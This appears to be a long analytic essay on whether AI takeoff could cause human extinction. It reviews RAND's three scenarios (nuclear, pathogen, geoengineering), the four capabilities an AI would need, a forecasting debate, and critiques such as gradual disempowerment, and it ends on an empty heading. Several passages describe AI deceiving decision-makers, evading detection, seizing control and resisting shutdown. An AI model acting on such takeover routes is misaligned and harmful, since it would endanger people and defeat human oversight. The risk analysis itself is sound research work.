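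Even a small chance of catastrophe from takeoff is enough to rank it above supervolcanoes. A 3 percent chance would be six times the 1 in 200 chance of a supereruption this century that RAND's figures imply, and few supereruptions would threaten everyone. Ranking takeoff above nuclear war is harder to justify, because nuclear weapons already exist and governments have come close to using them by mistake. That ranking depends much more on the claim that a nuclear war would leave survivors who could recover and a hostile superintelligence would not.

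## The case that human extinction by AI is very unlikely

Some researchers accept that AI could do enormous harm but doubt that even a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. An essay in the magazine Noema, for example, called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and expressed hope that research on flawed AI would get more attention.

The main argument for this view is that people are hard to wipe out. About eight billion people live in cities, deserts, mountains and the Arctic and on remote islands, and they don't all depend on the same food, water or power. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it. The review still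 concludes that some possible catastrophes are too large for people to avoid or defend against at present.

Another argument is that humanity has survived everything so far. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at RAND, called humans "an incredibly resilient species" in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*. This record is good evidence that long-standing dangers, such as volcanoes and asteroids, don't often wipe out species like ours, because otherwise we probably wouldn't be here. It is much weaker evidence about a danger nobody has faced before.

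### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that tested the resilience argument. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Every human had to die for the AI to succeed, so the collapse of civilisation wasn't enough.

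The team began with nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or gain control of the weapons without permission. The team concluded that none of these would lead to extinction, mainly because the weapons aren't destructive enough. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

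Pathogens came closer. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. Survival would be somewhat harder than these figures suggest, because the survivors would be scattered. At a death rate of 99.99 percent, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, and most villages would have none.

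The RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help the pathogens spread worldwide. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

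The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet. Industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable, whereas some people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The report calls malicious geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, an AI would have to hide a huge manufacturing effort from international monitors, and the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

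The study therefore shows that extinction would be very hard to cause, which is a more limited conclusion than its hypothesis. The hypothesis covers every possible scenario, so examining three could not prove it, and one of the three nearly disproved it. The likelihood of extinction also depends on how capable AI becomes and what goals it has, and the study didn't estimate either.

Across the three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things:

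1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, which makes each a warning sign. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen systems capable of scheming and deception. Operating without people looks the furthest off, since machines would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips.

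Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI posed no threat.

### Which objections hold

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, replied a month later with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The reply mainly objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later, if it wanted to. Conquerors usually force people to surrender rather than kill everyone in the territory they want. The reply cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people.

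This objection is good, because most of RAND's obstacles apply to an AI that people can still resist. An AI already in control wouldn't need to hide a chemical plant, and it could spend centuries reaching the last remote communities. But the objection assumes that an AI could take control, and Rotterdam is weak evidence for that. Germany had an army ready to occupy the Netherlands, and most Dutch people could expect to survive a surrender. Allied armies also drove the Germans out within five years, whereas there would be no outside army to reverse a worldwide AI takeover.

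RAND can also be criticised for looking at one method at a time. RAND acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, in which case a less lethal disease could still contribute to extinction, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The 800,000 survivors of a pandemic are therefore less reassuring than they first appear.

The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. That is true, but one reader commented that the Observatory should have given an example of another method. Neither side can test a claim about methods nobody has thought of. Such a claim makes RAND's conclusion less certain, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion.

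RAND assumes that an AI would need capable robots or human helpers to carry out a biological attack. The Observatory replies that the AI could hire or persuade people. That might work for the early steps, since people often do paid work without knowing what it is for, but not for the last steps, when the helpers would be dying too. Better robots would remove this obstacle. An AI that wanted to survive could wait for them, so the need for human maintainers may only delay extinction.

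Vermeer's claim that none of the scenarios could happen by accident is also incomplete. It is convincing for the three methods in the study, but the team didn't examine whether a superintelligence might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Finally, some critics complain that RAND treats extinction as the only outcome that matters. Asking a narrow question is reasonable, but RAND's answer doesn't cover the permanent loss of control that Bostrom's definition includes. The Debrief reports that RAND's own researchers disagreed about the threat from AI. Kalra and Jonathan Welburn did not think AI was currently an irreversible threat. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it did threaten humanity's future, and noted that extinction is not the only catastrophe it could cause.

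### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of extinction by AI and 11 who were worried about it. In a forecasting tournament the year before, the two camps had barely persuaded each other. The institute wanted to know whether more time and better arguments would help.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between sceptics and people worried about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them. Participants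 debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one excludes permanent AI rule over billions of people in a working economy.

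| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe outcome from AI by 2100 (extinction, half the population lost, or very low well-being) | 7.6% | 35% |
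| A severe outcome within about 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

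The worried group's final estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, which would require almost everyone to die, was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the death of 60 percent of humanity, the ratio was 32. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the disagreement, but a large gap remains without it.

Different expectations about timing explain much of the remaining disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take far longer to gain power over the physical world. They expected robots to lag behind and some important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4 percent for the worried group.

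The groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. The sceptics accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect it. One said that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to kill every cockroach on Earth. Besides the arguments about resources and rivals, the worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the world.

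Participants suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030. The most useful was a finding by the evaluator METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would lower their estimate from 25 to about 23 percent if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

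The groups disagreed partly because they trusted different evidence. If leading safety researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics tended to list everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while the worried group tended to list everything that had to go right for humanity to survive. Both methods are reasonable, and both give a low probability to whichever outcome has the longer list of conditions.

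These forecasts are weak evidence about the true odds. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is, and nobody has a proven record of forecasting this far ahead. Some answers were also unstable. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030. The median among worried participants was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent when they spent about an hour on a similar question.

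The sceptics gave low probabilities but were still concerned about AI. One argued that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says AI is very unlikely to cause extinction may mean that takeoff won't happen, that a hostile superintelligence couldn't kill everyone, or that people would stop it in time. The philosopher John Hawthorne and co-authors break the argument for the threat into two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Doubts about takeoff challenge the first premise. RAND's study concerns the second, so its findings about warheads and isolated communities would hold even if takeoff were certain.

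The evidence on whether takeoff will happen comes from the pace of AI research, and it now weakens the sceptics' case. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025, cited slowing progress as a reason for doubt, but METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that argument out of date. Forecasters had also expected slower progress. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens any estimate that relies on dangerous AI being many decades away, though it doesn't prove that a takeoff is coming.

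The claim that a superintelligence couldn't kill everyone has held up better, because faster AI research doesn't add warheads or make remote islands easier to reach. But better AI does make some of the other obstacles RAND identified easier to overcome, especially the need to deceive people and gain access to physical systems. The claim also depends on people still being able to resist.

Whether people would stop a dangerous AI in time depends partly on the AI's abilities and partly on institutions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously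 and maliciously, which weaken a major objection among sceptics in 2023, that the danger is purely theoretical. But these cases don't show that an AI could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

One of the 2023 sceptics expected that clear evidence of dangerous abilities would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. That is plausible, and the political response to AI in 2023 reassured some of the worried group. But it requires someone to be ready to act. A kill switch, for example, is useful only if people notice the problem while the switch still works and are willing to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND team, recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

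## The case that takeoff is the wrong description of AI risk

Lists of global catastrophes tend to treat AI takeoff like a volcanic eruption, as an event that has one source and a starting date and that either happens or doesn't. Some researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously reject this description. They make four objections, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

### What exactly is the hazard?

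Disaster specialists often split a risk into three parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. An earthquake in an empty desert is a large hazard but poses almost no risk, because exposure is close to zero. The same earthquake under a city does far less damage if the buildings are strong. Risk is the product of the three parts, so halving any one of them halves the risk. People can therefore reduce the risk from a volcano by reducing exposure or vulnerability, even if the hazard stays the same.

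In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) tries to apply this formula to AI and has trouble identifying the hazard. In one common story, somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard is then the virus, just as the missiles would be the direct hazard if an AI system started a nuclear war. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, not AI researchers. If it is possible, Benthall argues, someone might still invent it without AI, but later. People who fear it should therefore be urgently concerned with public health institutions and with laws that discourage anyone from making such a virus, with or without AI.

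The word "AI" is also vague. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people use it for chess programs, translation software, protein prediction and face matching, and argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Benthall prefers the writer Cal Newport's narrower phrase, "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents" (LLMs are large language models), but even this doesn't specify how long the horizon is or how dangerous the equipment is.

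This complaint is fair to any list with an entry marked only "AI", but less fair to takeoff, which is defined more narrowly. Benthall's point about timing is also weaker than it looks. If AI brought a dangerous virus forward by twenty years, the world would have twenty fewer years to improve vaccines and screening. Cheap expert help would also let more people try to make one.

One way to define the hazard precisely is to name a capability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In one example, the hazard is a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of such a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin admits that the choice of hazard is partly subjective, but naming a capability lets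 developers test a model for it before anyone uses it to do harm.

Benthall's argument is weakest for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the hazard. He recognises this as a different kind of risk and asks what would make humanity vulnerable to it. He wants researchers to study the energy and components such a system would need, how easily people could sabotage the supply, and who would pay to run it. RAND's finding that an AI would have to operate without human maintainers is the kind of answer he is looking for.

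Three legal scholars, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), had already used the formula to criticise the whole study of existential risk. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, they argue that researchers have concentrated on hazards big enough to destroy humanity by themselves, although a small shock can also ruin a fragile society. Their examples of fragility include centralised power grids, dependence on a few staple crops, and nuclear forces ready to launch as soon as a warning system reports an attack. They call the slow, tangled collapses that might follow "boring apocalypses".

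Even without superintelligence, AI could reduce or worsen these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues describe a surveillance system that might catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same system might help a dictator find opponents, or reveal the hidden nuclear weapons that countries rely on to deter an attack.

However, Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. People who fear takeoff would put a hostile superintelligence in the same group. The formula also treats hazard and vulnerability as independent, but they wouldn't be if a superintelligence could adapt to people's defences. The formula is useful for AI that people misuse or rely on too much, but much less useful for the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

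Critics in the press often make a simpler argument about vulnerability. They say AI is dangerous because people are careless, gullible or malicious, so we should work on those failings and not on superintelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. If that counts as a human failing, so does every technological disaster, and we learn very little from the argument. We might also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

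### Harms that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. One example is Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

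Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use household devices to attack communication networks. Humanity could survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Because people no longer trust what they see or hear, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

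In the decisive case, people could prevent the disaster by not building one dangerous system. In the 2040 story, many ordinary systems each damage a different part of society, and the damage compounds where those parts depend on one another, so leaving out any one system would not prevent the disaster. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different safeguards for each kind of risk. For decisive risk, the safeguard is central control of advanced AI, similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, it is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses across the banking system.

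One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. No hostile superintelligence would stop the survivors of the 2040 disaster from rebuilding. The story is therefore a more convincing example of a global catastrophic risk than of an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that claims only a catastrophic risk.

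Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring and computer simulations, but accepts that researchers still don't know which early signals would show that a society is close to collapse. The hypothesis will be hard to test until they do.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that existing and near-term AI can worsen other existential risks, for example by damaging the political conditions people need to deal with them. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require AI to cause an irreversible collapse by itself.

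Accumulative risk is also compatible with takeoff. A takeoff could last for decades, and the job losses and political decay in the 2040 story could happen during it. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that takeoff is a single event with a date.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a different slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, humanity gradually loses its influence over an economy that may be growing quickly. This does not require a collapse or an AI system seizing power.

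The argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a harsh ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but people can keep them more easily when they could also go on strike or refuse to fight.

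If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to people. Competition would make it hard to keep people in these jobs. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept slower human officials might fall behind its rivals, so each decision to hand over work could look sensible to the person making it.

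Changes in one part of society could also speed up changes in the others. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that suited them. A government that got its revenue from those companies would depend less on taxing wages, so it would have less reason to listen to workers. AI-made media might persuade people that all of this was normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of influence could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if nobody set out to cause it.

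The best reply is that people don't need to be economically useful to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property, vote in large numbers and often get what they want from governments. People could also use capable AI advisers to defend their interests. Pensioners are only a partial precedent, though, because they live in countries that still depend on other people's work. No society has yet protected its people's interests when it needed almost none of them to work.

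Kulveit and colleagues' argument is probably the most serious challenge to the usual description of AI risk, because it gives a reason why the loss might be irreversible, which the 2040 story does not. It also doesn't depend on AI systems having secret goals. But it requires AI good enough to replace people at nearly everything, and a takeoff is one way to produce such AI, so the argument is an alternative to a sudden takeover more than to takeoff itself.

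### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society so quickly. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions choose to use it. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

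Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often confuse. Researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital, for example, can't use a new diagnostic system until someone has tested it, trained the staff and decided who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They also think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

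Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, but they present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They describe their essay as stating a worldview, not defending it point by point. A reader could agree that slow change is most likely and still worry about a 10 percent chance of much faster change.

The main published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. It also argues against giving risks lower priority because they are speculative or not yet immediate, and against relying on controlling AI systems without making sure they have the right goals. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor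 are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

The argument from slow adoption also does not rule out takeoff, because an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work, without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to adopt them. METR's evidence of faster progress came from inside such a company. AI research could speed up inside a few companies even if adoption across the economy took decades.

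Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar gap for misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore base their case for safety on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, since an AI system acting against human wishes wouldn't wait for organisations to adopt it either.

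They prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Their main example of resilience is cybersecurity. Software that finds security flaws has been far better at it than unaided people for years, and anyone could download it. After a period in which teenagers could bring down major websites, defenders used the software to repair their own systems.

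This is good evidence about harms that people survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence that could prevent the repairs. The plan also has a serious weakness because it relies on resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit governments have done little to build so far.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. They chart views about AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its power to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are high on the first axis and low on the second. People who want to protect existing jobs and institutions from AI are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both.

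The restatement takes the prospect of automated AI research more seriously than the 2025 essay's rejection of fast takeoff might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to give early warning of its effects. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

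That result doesn't contradict METR's, because METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear measure of success. The important question is how much of AI research consists of such tasks. If most of it does, a company could speed up its research a great deal even while its models still wrote poor papers. If progress depends on deciding which questions are worth asking, the loop might stall until models improve at that too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which is sensible because the results will soon be out of date.

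They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is, in their view, only one of many defences. Someone who fears takeoff can agree with much of this, since better-defended power grids and hospitals would be useful in almost any scenario. The two sides disagree about whether these defences would be enough.

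### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The remaining objection is to the effects of talking about takeoff, whether or not one is likely. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argued that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention and resources away from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs. Lawmakers and researchers can take on only so many problems, and money spent on one danger isn't available for another.

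Richards and colleagues compare extinction caused by AI with an asteroid strike, which could be terrible but gets relatively little money because it is so unlikely. They also say that priorities can conflict directly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a dangerous system from escaping control, but could make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies. They object to ranking AI extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't want research on it to stop. Their case depends heavily on their view that AI extinction is extremely unlikely. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent could accept everything they wrote about limited resources and reach the opposite conclusion.

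The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument behind such complaints. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't yet exist. These effects are supposed to distract people from present harms.

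Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this chain. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction, and that executives influenced policy in many industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Attention to one kind of risk can also increase attention to others. Still, they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms without lowering the risk of extinction.

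Their examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the debate about extinction. One author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

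Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions.

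The table shows the changes in ratings among people who read the headlines about existential risk. "Not significant" means that the result could easily be due to chance, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
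| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. Distraction should have lowered concern about those harms, but concern fell on only one of these measures, the rating of impact in Study 2, and that result did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

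The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines. A rating scale also lets people express more concern about everything, whereas parliaments have to choose which bills to debate and foundations which projects to fund. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about these choices.

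*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise notes that the experiments leave open how warnings about extinction affect political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets, grants and legislative time, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. That would be difficult, because ChatGPT's release increased interest in both extinction and documented harms at about the same time.

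Extinction messages may also not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction messages are unlikely to distract the public, though they could still influence a small number of officials and funders.

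### How each objection would change a risk list

If Benthall is right, the entries for engineered pathogens and nuclear war should each include an estimate of how much AI increases the danger. Any separate entry for loss of control would need to cover what an escaped system could do and which human weaknesses it would exploit.

If Kasirzadeh is right, AI would stay on the list of existential risks, but people would track it differently. Climate change already appears on such lists without a starting date, so a gradual AI risk could too. Besides the chance of a takeover by 2100, the compilers could report changes in the reliability of power grids or in public trust. For gradual disempowerment, they might look at how much government revenue still comes from human work and how many important decisions people can still reverse.

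If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, takeoff would move from the main list of risks to a watch list. Evidence that AI could do open-ended research would be one reason to move it back. The main list would give more space to particular misuses of AI and to how well hospitals, power companies and governments could cope with them. This is easier to put into practice under their 2026 position than their 2025 one, because the 2026 position includes a plan to look for evidence that would prove them wrong.

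The distraction argument would change where takeoff ranks among risks, but not its description or probability. An asteroid strike is still a real hazard when governments decide to spend little on it. If warnings about takeoff do take money and legislative time from work on present harms, people who compile lists of risks should weigh that against the chance that the warnings are right when deciding whether to place takeoff near the top.

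## Estimating the odds across hazards

Whether warnings about takeoff are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Estimating this for any hazard requires estimating how often the event happens and how likely it is to kill everyone when it does. Geologists can measure how often supervolcanoes erupt, but both estimates for AI takeoff come from argument and opinion.

### Eruptions and asteroids

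A super-eruption throws out more than 1,000 gigatonnes of material. According to the University of Bristol's *Time between world-changing volcanic super-eruptions less than previously thought*, that is enough to cover a continent in ash and change the weather for decades. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018), by Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, estimates how often such eruptions happen, using a database of known eruptions and allowing for the many that have gone unrecorded.

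One statistical estimate is that super-eruptions occur once every 17,000 years on average, with a 95 percent interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. This implies about a 1 in 230 chance of a super-eruption before 2100, with a range of 1 in 70 to 1 in 650. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* gives an older estimate of once every 100,000 to 200,000 years. Even an estimate based on a geological record can therefore change by a factor of six or more when statisticians treat gaps in the record differently.

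Other research makes the approach more credible. *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018) found that eruptions of all sizes follow one mathematical pattern, which helps researchers estimate how often the rare large ones happen from the common small ones. The gaps between eruptions of similar size also appear random, so a long gap doesn't make a supervolcano "overdue". *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often large eruptions happen using Antarctic ice, which preserves their sulphur even if nobody has found the volcano.

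The chance that a super-eruption would kill everyone is much harder to estimate. The largest of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at about 0.01 percent over a century. Given the 17,000-year figure, this implies that only about one super-eruption in sixty would be an existential catastrophe. That ratio rests on Ord's judgement because it could not be calculated from any record.

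Asteroid impacts have the most reliable estimates because astronomers can look for the asteroids. One at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which would make the chance 1 in 5,000 per century. But astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of these asteroids, and *Extinction of the human species* cites Ord's estimate that the chance for the coming century is only about 1 in 120,000.

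### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

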